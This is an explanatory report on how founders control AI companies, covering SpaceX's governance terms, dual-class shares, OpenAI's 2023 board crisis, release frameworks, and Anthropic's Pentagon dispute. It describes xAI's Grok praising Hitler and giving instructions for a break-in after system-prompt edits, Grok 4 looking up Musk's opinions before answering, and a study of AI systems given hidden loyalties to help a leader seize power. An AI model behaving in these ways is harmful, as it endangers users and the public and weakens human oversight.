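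Nasdaq normally requires a majority of independent directors and independent committees to choose directors and set executives' pay. A "controlled company", in which one holder has more than half of the votes, can opt out, and SpaceX uses some of these exemptions. Five of its first eight directors count as independent under Nasdaq's rules, but the committee that handles pay and nominations includes Antonio Gracias, who is not one of the five and sits on the boards of two other Musk companies. Outside shareholders therefore lose the assurance that independent people choose the directors and decide what Musk earns.

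SpaceX's audit committee, whose members must be independent, reviews deals between SpaceX and Musk's other businesses. SpaceX adopted this policy when it went public, four months after buying xAI, which Musk also controlled.

Federal rules require shareholders to hold only $2,000 to $25,000 of stock to submit a proposal, according to amuse on X's *Why SpaceX's S-1 Is the Century's Most Important Corporate Document*. SpaceX has adopted a stricter Texas rule. Its prospectus describes the minimum stake both as 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, and as either $1 million of stock or 3%. Many funds could meet a $1 million minimum, but hardly any investor could meet a 3% minimum.

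Under either version, the fund must hold its shares for six months before the meeting and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power, which it can't do without soliciting Musk. It would lose the vote anyway, but it also loses the chance to make the board respond in public and to show how many other investors agree, as Meta's shareholders could with their 2022 proposals.

In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues directors or officers on the company's behalf for harm they have done to it. Bringing one at SpaceX also requires 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion. SpaceX told investors that a federal court had upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company, though other plaintiffs may challenge it.

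A fund that qualified would then have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Gross negligence, which can be enough in Delaware, would not be. The fund may therefore have no case against a founder who sincerely but recklessly misjudges the danger of a hazardous technology.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) explains that SpaceX's bylaws send shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court, with arbitration as a fallback. Arbitration, a private process in which arbitrators replace a judge, applies only after another court has refused, in a final judgment, to transfer the dispute to the Business Court. If the courts also reject arbitration, the case goes to a federal court in Houston. Some early reports incorrectly said that all shareholder disputes would go to mandatory arbitration.

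Investors must bring their claims individually in all of these places, and they give up the right to a jury. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*, the loss of class actions is the main change, because courts can review an arbitration award as thoroughly as a Texas judgment. If a company misled 100,000 people and each lost $2,000 as a result, their losses would total $200 million, but few would find it worth hiring a lawyer for their own claim. If more than three people bring similar claims in arbitration, the others must wait until the first claim filed is over.

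The US Securities and Exchange Commission began allowing such arbitration clauses only in September 2025, Sen, Kerber and McGee reported for Reuters. SpaceX had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Lawyers expect court challenges, and Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* adds that the company could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

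A Class B share becomes a one-vote Class A share when its holder sells it, so the fund can't gain influence by buying ten-vote shares. Whenever other Class B holders sell, Musk's share of the votes rises, even if he buys nothing. Holders can, however, pass Class B shares to relatives, certain trusts and heirs with the extra votes intact. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and entities that the charter permits. The charter would allow Musk to leave control of SpaceX to his children, as Altman testified Musk had once talked of doing with OpenAI.

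The fund can still sell its shares. That would end its exposure to SpaceX's losses, but it would not stop the release.

### Meta, Alphabet and Palantir

Meta reports that Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes with 13.6% of the equity. This is close to the textbook formula, which gives him 61% if all his shares carry ten votes and everyone else's carry one. He owns nearly all of the Class B stock, which carries the ten votes. Meta's charter sets no end date for the extra votes.

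At Alphabet, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a little over half the votes through Class B shares that make up about 6% of the company's stock. If every other share had one vote, their ten-vote shares would give them 39%. They have more because nearly half of Alphabet's shares are Class C, which have no votes. When half of a company's shares are non-voting, a founder with ten-vote shares needs only about 4.5% of the equity for a majority. Alphabet can also use Class C shares to pay staff and buy other companies without diluting the founders' control. SpaceX's charter allows it to issue 10 billion non-voting shares, though it had none outstanding when it went public.

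Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in 2019 but remained directors and kept their votes. Shares that carry ten votes each can therefore let founders control a company without running it. Founders in this position can still decide who leads an AI developer, although they may no longer see its daily safety decisions.

Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to armies, intelligence agencies and businesses, created Class F shares for its founders Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and Stephen Cohen when it went public in 2020. The number of votes these shares carry rises and falls to keep the founders' combined vote at 49.999999%. If everyone else has *T* votes and the founders' other shares carry *F*, the Class F shares carry almost exactly *T* − *F*, which brings the founders' total to just below *T*.

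For example, if the public has 1,000 votes and the founders' other shares carry 300, the Class F shares supply about 700. If the founders then sell 100 one-vote shares to the public, the public has 1,100 votes, the founders' other shares carry 200, and the Class F shares supply about 900. The founders have sold part of their stake but still cast almost half of the votes. Because some shareholders never vote, this is normally enough to win.

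Palantir's arrangement lasts as long as the founders and their affiliates together hold a minimum number of shares. The minimum was originally 100 million, which was roughly 4% of the company in 2025. The founders can therefore sell most of their stock without affecting their control, whereas founders with an ordinary dual-class structure lose their majority if they sell enough shares.

### Investors' objections and sunset clauses

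The heads of the New York State and New York City pension systems and of CalPERS, California's public pension fund, wrote to SpaceX on 13 May 2026. The Texas Lawbook lists six objections from their letter: permanent extra votes, the limits on removing Musk, mandatory arbitration, controlled-company status, Texas's barriers to derivative suits, and Musk holding three top posts while leading several other companies. The funds asked for one vote per share, so that those who bear most of the financial risk have a matching say.

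On 9 June, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to the unequal votes and to Class B holders' right to elect most of the board for as long as a single Class B share exists (CII, 2026).

The Council of Institutional Investors has long argued that companies listing with unequal voting rights should adopt a sunset clause that ends those rights within seven years, unless each class of shareholders agrees to an extension. A sunset clause can also take effect when a founder leaves management, dies or falls below a minimum stake. A clause triggered by leaving management would have ended Page and Brin's extra votes in 2019, and one triggered by death would stop Musk's heirs from inheriting control. Neither would affect Zuckerberg while he runs Meta.

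One vote per share would cut Zuckerberg's vote from 61% to 13.6%. Musk's vote at SpaceX would fall only to about 46%, if he had sold nothing and the award shares were still outstanding. He would still win any vote in which fewer than about 86% of the other shares took part. A sunset clause at SpaceX would therefore have limited effect unless it also ended the special Class B rights over the board and over Musk's removal.

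Seven years is also a long time in AI, about twice as long as xAI has existed. A clause starting at SpaceX's listing would leave Musk's votes unchanged until 2033. A company could instead make the extra votes lapse if the founder overrode a documented safety warning, but that would give the founder a reason to keep such warnings from being written down.

Defenders of these structures reply that founders need protection from investors who want quick returns. Sonnenfeld and Tian say that Alphabet's founders and Warren Buffett used their extra votes to make decade-long bets that paid off. A founder facing a sunset date might avoid any project that would still be losing money when the votes came up for renewal, possibly including an expensive safety programme.

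This is a reasonable defence of extra votes, but not of SpaceX's limits on lawsuits. A founder can ignore quarterly profits without being protected from lawsuits by investors who say the company misled them. The usual case for such limits is that many shareholder suits enrich lawyers at the company's expense. amuse on X, a partisan newsletter that supports SpaceX's terms, says "This is not entrenchment" and calls what the terms eliminate "parasitic". Even if many suits are worthless, a $53 billion threshold also blocks the good ones.

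Musk can sell his vested SpaceX shares after 366 days, and under the Class B rules he could sell most of them without losing control of the board. This weakens the company's argument to investors that his large stake gives him a financial reason to help it succeed.

### Would more power for investors make the technology safer?

Investors' interests match the public's only when a disaster would cost them money. In the earlier example, a $20 billion company could earn $100 million from a release with a one in a thousand chance of causing $500 billion of damage. A founder whose whole fortune was in the company would gain by going ahead.

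A pension fund that owns 1% of every listed company, including this one, would gain $1 million from the release. In a disaster, it would lose its $200 million stake, plus 1% of whatever the other companies lose. It should oppose the release if those companies would lose more than $80 billion, which is 16% of the total damage. This favours giving votes to diversified investors, but only for some hazards. In a financial system failure or a large cyberattack, other companies' losses could easily exceed 16% of the damage. They might not if a product injured people without much affecting other companies' profits, and the fund would then gain from the release, as the founder does.

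Investors would also need to know about the danger, and they usually have less information than the company's own engineers. They elect directors once a year but do not vote on product releases. According to The Next Web, SpaceX planned to sell an unusually large 30% of its offering to individuals, and small shareholders seldom organise or even vote. The pension funds' six objections all concern shareholder rights, and even if the funds won on all six, investors could use their new power to demand faster releases.

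Giving investors more power would therefore probably make a hazardous technology more profitable, but safer mainly where an accident would hurt the company itself or the wider market. Where caution is expensive and most of the victims would be outsiders, it could make the technology less safe by exposing a careful founder to the takeover pressure that Hart and Zingales describe.

Restoring the board's power to dismiss the founder is a better goal for anyone worried about safety. Directors can act within hours and see internal warnings, and the founder would keep the votes needed to refuse a takeover. But this change would do little on its own at SpaceX, whose charter lets Musk replace most of the directors by signing a written consent, "without a meeting, without prior notice and without a vote". He could remove directors on the same day they dismissed him. To make the board's power useful,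 SpaceX would also need a waiting period before a controlling shareholder could remove directors who had halted a release.

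## How staff, investors and reputation can outweigh a board

Sam Altman had none of Musk's formal protections when OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023. By his own account he had no direct stake in the company, and he held only one of its six board seats. A nonprofit governed all of OpenAI, including the business that sold ChatGPT, and the nonprofit's directors could replace the chief executive without asking investors or staff. Four of them did so, but four days after the announcement Altman had his job back and three of those directors were leaving the board.

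### From dismissal to return

The four directors made the decision on Thursday 16 November, when they signed a document ending Altman's employment, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The four were Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Altman and Brockman held the other two seats.

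The directors announced the dismissal on Friday, writing that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job (OpenAI, 2023). They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed.

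Altman's dismissal came weeks before many employees expected to be paid for their shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of staff shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they now expected no sale, or one at a lower price. That night the deal looked safe again because staff were working to bring Altman back.

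On Sunday night the directors refused to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI, committed the same day to hiring Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary.

On Monday, employees told the directors in a published letter to resign and reinstate both men. The letter had nearly 500 signatures when Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced it. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

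The directors gave way late on Tuesday 21 November. Fortune (2023) reported an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board of former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat. Altman did not regain his own board seat until March 2024, but he told staff, in a message released jointly with Taylor, that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer.

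### Why the directors could not make the dismissal stick

The board had authority over job titles, contracts and the nonprofit's property, but it could not make anyone work for OpenAI. The company's value lay mostly in the skills of its researchers and engineers.

Employees who quit in protest usually lose their income, and they achieve little if their colleagues stay. Microsoft's job offer removed the first problem and reduced the second, because a whole team could move together. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement, but he acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). Courthouse News reported that Nadella also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a rival or joining Google or xAI. Microsoft had prepared for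 both outcomes, and Nadella said publicly that he would back Altman whether he returned to OpenAI or joined Microsoft.

The offer also changed what the directors could achieve by holding out. In the letter, staff complained that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Destroying the company could serve that mission if the aim is to make AI safe and the company has become a danger to it, but not if the same people can carry on the same work at Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit would have no authority. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, California Insider reported.

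Some employees reasoned the same way. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 that she signed the letter because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, according to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms. If so, not all 747 signatures were votes of confidence in Altman.

Money gave staff another reason to sign. Thrive was leading both the purchase of their shares and the investors' effort to restore Altman, so employees could see that his return would get them paid. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale was going ahead again as soon as he returned. Nobody has established how many people signed for the money, how many out of loyalty and how many because everyone around them was signing.

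No one knows how many of the signatories would have left. They wrote that they "may choose to resign", which committed them to little, and a person familiar with the talks told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that the directors were ready to test the threat. But the directors could not wait long to find out. Rivals were approaching OpenAI's researchers, and Salesforce's chief executive offered to match their pay. Customers were contacting two competitors, Anthropic and Cohere, and investors were considering a lawsuit. Each departure would have made the next more likely, so the company could have collapsed even if the signatories had been bluffing.

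The directors weakened their position by explaining so little. Sutskever had given them a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, yet staff complained that they had never seen any written evidence. Shear, whom the board had appointed, threatened to resign unless it produced written evidence, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Altman and Brockman could easily reach the staff. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of the two men phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", Piedmont Exedra reported.

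Murati could have supplied some of the missing credibility. By several accounts, she had given Sutskever screenshots and other material for his memo. But Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to justify its decision before she would serve as interim chief executive, and that she never told her team how much her complaints had influenced that decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own position would help decide it.

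Altman later said of the board's legal power to fire him that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure, California Insider reported. Questioned at the trial, he pointed out that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. The board did take all three steps, which shows that legal authority matters little when directors have only one workable choice.

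A better-prepared board might have kept enough of the staff to survive. These directors gave Microsoft and other important partners no warning, did not secure their interim chief executive's support and published almost none of their evidence. But better planning would not have removed the share sale or Microsoft's wish to employ the team, and consulting investors or staff in advance would have given Altman time to organise.

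### Competing explanations for the dismissal

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out why the previous board had fired Altman. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm concluded that the directors had acted because trust between them and Altman had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development.

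WilmerHale found that the directors' public statement accurately described their reasons and that they had acted within their discretion. It also found that they had rushed, had not investigated fully and had not given Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This is the broadest investigation of the episode, but Taylor and Summers, who commissioned it, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

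The former directors agree that they had lost trust in Altman but think they had good grounds. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports testimony in which Toner said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley spoke of a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. She also doubted that the nonprofit could meaningfully supervise the business just as the stakes for safety were about to rise.

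Sutskever's testimony shows that the decision to remove Altman was less sudden than it looked. He had been considering it for at least a year, Reuters reported, and wrote his memo at the board's request. In the memo, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He told the court that such conduct did not serve "any grand goal", including safe AGI. He changed sides because he wanted to save the company from destruction, not because he had decided his accusations were wrong.

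Murati made similar complaints about Altman. As early as September 2022, she had written to him that "constant panic" about projects and people was producing chaos. In her recorded testimony, she said he told different people opposite things and sometimes deceived her. She described her concerns as "completely management related". Yet Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported that she wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

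Altman denied being dishonest. The jury did not have to decide whom to believe because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Several witnesses also had interests in the outcome. Sutskever and Murati now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, although Sutskever's OpenAI stake, worth about $7 billion, gave him a reason not to damage the company.

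There is some evidence that safety played a part. Field reports that some of the alleged lies and omissions concerned OpenAI's safety processes. Zilis, a former OpenAI director and Musk's former liaison with OpenAI, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT being released without any communication with the board. But that release came a year before the dismissal, and Toner's summary of the board's reasons doesn't mention a dangerous product. Accounts from WilmerHale and Murati also suggest that the cause was not a safety dispute. Three years after the dismissal, Stokel-Walker still describes the dynamics behind it as contested.

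The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because lost trust could have been a safety problem even if no particular safety concern caused the dismissal. Directors who supervise a hazardous technology learn most of what they know about it from the chief executive and senior staff. If they believe the chief executive misleads them, they cannot judge whether the next release is safe, even if they have no complaint about the last one. The safeguard Altman himself proposed in 2015, a board that must consent to dangerous releases, would have depended on the same information.

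### Founders who had the votes and still left

Travis Kalanick of Uber and Adam Neumann of WeWork had the formal power that Altman lacked, but both lost their jobs. In *Ousted*, Aran and Pollman use these and other cases to argue that legal scholars overrate founders' voting rights. A founder with enough votes can refuse to leave, but can't force anyone to lend to the company, invest in it or work for it.

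Kalanick resigned as Uber's chief executive in June 2017 after a series of scandals, including the company's use of a program called Greyball to evade law enforcement. The investors who pushed him out held only 40% of the votes, and he had the right to appoint additional directors. He stayed on the board, so Benchmark, one of those investors, sued to remove him. Benchmark alleged that he had concealed misconduct to get the right to fill three new seats.

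The parties settled as part of an investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank. Kalanick sold SoftBank nearly a third of his 10% stake, and Uber enlarged its board from 11 to 17 directors, which diluted his influence. He left the board in December 2019, two and a half years after he resigned as chief executive.

Neumann had a majority of WeWork's votes when the office-rental company tried to go public in 2019. Investors balked at its valuation, its business model and his behaviour, and WeWork shelved the offering. The company then needed money from elsewhere, as did Neumann, who had borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars from banks against his WeWork shares and might have had to hand over more assets if the shares lost value. SoftBank, already the largest investor, offered to rescue both. It agreed to buy most of his shares, pay him consulting fees and lend him $500 million to repay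 the banks. Neumann gave up control despite his majority, though his votes helped him get very favourable terms.

John Foley of the exercise-bike maker Peloton was in a similar position. He and two co-founders held about 58% of the votes, so the hedge fund Blackwells Capital could not outvote them and tried to persuade Foley to leave. Peloton's share price had collapsed, and Goldman Sachs was asking him for more collateral on his personal loans. He stepped down in 2022, though he denied that the loans were the main reason.

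This kind of pressure doesn't always force a founder out. Zuckerberg stayed at Meta through a major privacy scandal and a fall of more than half in its share price. Aran and Pollman attribute this largely to Meta's cash, which meant it didn't need a new investor who could demand his departure as a condition of investing.

Aran and Pollman conclude that a founder's control is strongest in a profitable company that obeys the law, and weakest in an unprofitable one with serious legal or cultural problems. Personal debts, exhaustion and the loss of employees' confidence can add to the pressure on a founder. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on selected examples, mostly of founders who left. Aran and Pollman acknowledge that the frequency of such departures is hard to quantify, so investors cannot use their study to estimate how likely a bad founder is to leave.

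The same explanation fits OpenAI, although the founder won there. The investors and staff OpenAI needed wanted Altman to stay, whereas those at Uber and WeWork wanted the founder gone. Aran and Pollman find this somewhat reassuring, because regulators, employees and the public tend to intervene when a founder does something illegal or grossly unethical.

Aran and Pollman's argument is less reassuring for hazardous technology. Investors and lenders usually act when they are losing money or expect to, so they have little reason to stop a profitable release that mainly endangers other people. Employees are better placed to act in time. They may know about the danger before outsiders do, and Aran and Pollman note that employees leak information, walk out or resign in large numbers when they think a company has abandoned its ethical standards.

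### What happens if AI replaces the staff

Employees have this leverage only as long as the company needs them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could end that dependence. The paper is mainly about illegitimate seizures of political power. Leaders who attempt this have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and some attempts have failed because those people refused. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would need to persuade fewer people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include the heads of AI companies among those who might attempt to seize power, alongside heads of state and military leaders.

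They identify three features of AI that could make such a seizure easier. An organisation's leader could openly direct a workforce of AI systems that obeyed only that leader. Someone who helped build the systems could give them a hidden loyalty, which might persist after governments or other companies began to rely on them. A small group could have sole access to the most capable systems for long enough to gain an advantage over everyone else.

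Replacing staff with AI would make it harder for employees to stop a project by walking out. Suppose a laboratory has 770 employees and needs 500 of them to keep operating. If 271 walk out, the work stops. If AI reduces the number needed to 50, the work stops only when 721 walk out, and the founder can choose the 50 most loyal people for the essential jobs. Dissenters could still alert the press or a regulator, but they could no longer halt the project themselves. They would also have less to report if the founder gave sensitive work to AI systems that no colleague supervised.

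The argument assumes that AI will become capable enough to replace senior researchers and managers as well as routine staff, and that the systems will reliably do what one person wants. It also assumes that this person can gain the advantage before rivals, regulators and the rest of the company respond. Each assumption is open to challenge. An AI company would still depend on chip suppliers, electricity, customers and the courts. Competitors and governments would have capable AI of their own. Replacement would probably be gradual, which would give employees time to demand safeguards while they still had bargaining power, if they realised they needed to act then.

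The most doubtful assumption is that AI systems would obey the founder. Developers cannot yet be sure that their systems share anyone's aims, and a founder who removed most of the human staff would lose the people most likely to notice a system pursuing aims of its own. This weakens the claim that a founder could safely rule through AI, but the public would still be at risk, because a founder might try anyway and lose control to the systems.

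Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards that would partly replace the check that reluctant employees now provide. Developers would train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone, including the head of the company that built them, seize power illegitimately. Outside experts would test the systems for hidden loyalties, and strong security would make it harder to tamper with them. Companies would disclose more about what their systems can do and how they use them. Several independent bodies would have access to the most capable systems, so that no single group had exclusive access.

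These measures have drawbacks. Wider access to powerful systems creates more opportunities for theft and careless use. A system trained to refuse illegitimate orders might also mistakenly refuse a proper order to shut down. And the founder's company would write the rules and train the system to follow them, so outsiders would need a way to check that the company had not made an exception for the founder.

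Replacing staff with AI would not always strengthen the founder, however. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees used the threat of mass resignation to defeat the board. If AI systems had done most of the company's work and the directors had controlled access to them, that threat would have mattered much less and Altman's dismissal might have held, whereas if Altman had controlled access, the directors might not have been able to replace him even briefly. It can also be unclear who is in charge during such a dispute. OpenAI had three chief executives between Friday and Sunday, and texts between Altman and Murati indicate that she had rehired him as the board was preparing to replace her. A company that relies on AI labour would therefore need to settle in advance whose instructions its systems follow during a dispute and who can change access to them.

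## How founders decide what AI systems are released and who may use them

Altman's 2015 plan for OpenAI required the board's consent to dangerous releases, but the company's current Preparedness Framework, which it rewrote in April 2025, leaves the decision to the chief executive or someone he designates. In a May 2026 companion document on Californian and European law, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

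### From a test result to a release at OpenAI

Before releasing a powerful model, OpenAI tests whether it could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI development. Staff compare the results with two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could make an existing way of causing severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could create a new one. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

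OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical capability needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

OpenAI staff describe the model's abilities in one report and its safeguards in another. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reviews both and judges how much risk remains. It then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and need not follow the group's advice. A safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can still halt the release.

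Tests alone cannot determine whether a model is safe enough to release. Suppose a model could help novices grow a dangerous virus, and OpenAI's filters block 99% of attempts to get that help. If 10,000 people each try once, 100 will get it. Someone has to decide whether 100 is few enough, and at OpenAI that person is also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model in those circumstances, having previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that overall risk would not rise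 meaningfully. But the clause could worsen the unilateralist's curse, because one company's mistaken release would give the others a reason to relax their own rules.

OpenAI publishes its test findings with each frontier model, but outsiders learn little about the internal debate. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to make so little public.

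### Who decides at other companies

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a system of capability thresholds, risk reports, executive approvals and, in some cases, external review. Other large developers have comparable documents, but some are vague about who decides.

| Company and document | Who advises | Who decides | What is unclear |
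|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | How often the decision goes against the advice |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 versions) | Internal safety teams, sometimes outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Whether they must defer to the board |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Teams that prepare a safety case | An "appropriate" governance body | Which body, and who sits on it |
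| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team | Who belongs to it |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Staff responsible for particular risks | Not stated | Who approves a release |

At Meta and xAI, it may matter little which official approves a release, because Zuckerberg and Musk can replace that official. Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has less protection from being replaced because Page and Brin control Alphabet.

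These procedures mainly cover new models with dangerous abilities. But a company can change what an existing chatbot tells millions of people by editing a few sentences of its instructions, without coming near a threshold for weapons or cyberattacks.

### Musk's changes to Grok

Grok answers users' questions publicly on the social network X. By the summer of 2025 Musk controlled X and xAI, which had merged in March. On 18 June he objected to Grok's answer that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. He called the answer a "major fail", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and wrote that he was working on it. Three days later he asked X users for "divisive facts" that xAI could use to retrain the model. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

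That weekend xAI edited Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. It added instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The public could read these additions because xAI had begun publishing its prompts in May, after an unauthorised edit made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. At the same time, xAI had promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review.

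On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were prone to anti-white activism. It also gave users instructions for breaking into a named man's home and described raping him. xAI deleted posts, temporarily limited Grok to producing images and removed the line about political incorrectness.

Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July xAI apologised. It said that an update to the code behind the Grok account, separate from the underlying language model, had restored obsolete instructions for 16 hours, causing Grok to echo extremist posts. The instructions said that Grok was not afraid to offend politically correct people and should reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI removed the obsolete code and restructured the system. Within days it had to correct its newest model, Grok 4, because users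 had found it searching for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions.

Only xAI has the records that could confirm its explanation, and no public evidence shows that Musk ordered the harmful wording or knew that the old instructions were active. But the instructions resembled what he had been asking for in public, so even if the update was an accident, it pushed Grok in a direction he had already chosen.

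Musk's control also let him change Grok very quickly. On 10 July he apologised for an "idiotic" answer in which Grok had named misinformation among the greatest threats to Western civilisation, and promised to fix it in the morning. The New York Times later reported that the next day's version named low fertility rates instead. Changing a public system overnight lets a founder correct faults quickly, but it leaves little time to test the change against hostile users. The review that xAI had promised in May either did not cover the July update or failed to catch the problem.

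### Anthropic's refusal of military uses

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when a founder refused to remove limits on Claude's use. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person approving each attack. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), noting that Anthropic could not enforce these terms technically or see directly how the military was using the model.

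In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on autonomous killing and surveillance. In emails over the following months, Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible what existing law "was not written to address". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

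On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that these threats conflict, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. On 26 February, Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

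The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

The law that Hegseth cited concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. Three days after the announcement, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, justified the designation in a four-page memo, arguing that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. Yet on 4 March, a day after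 Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. She also found that designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk was arbitrary and that the company did not meet the legal definition of one. She rejected a claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June.

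Anthropic nevertheless remained blacklisted, because Hegseth had also designated it under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That designation was before a different court. Michael said on 3 September that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

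Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that the third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

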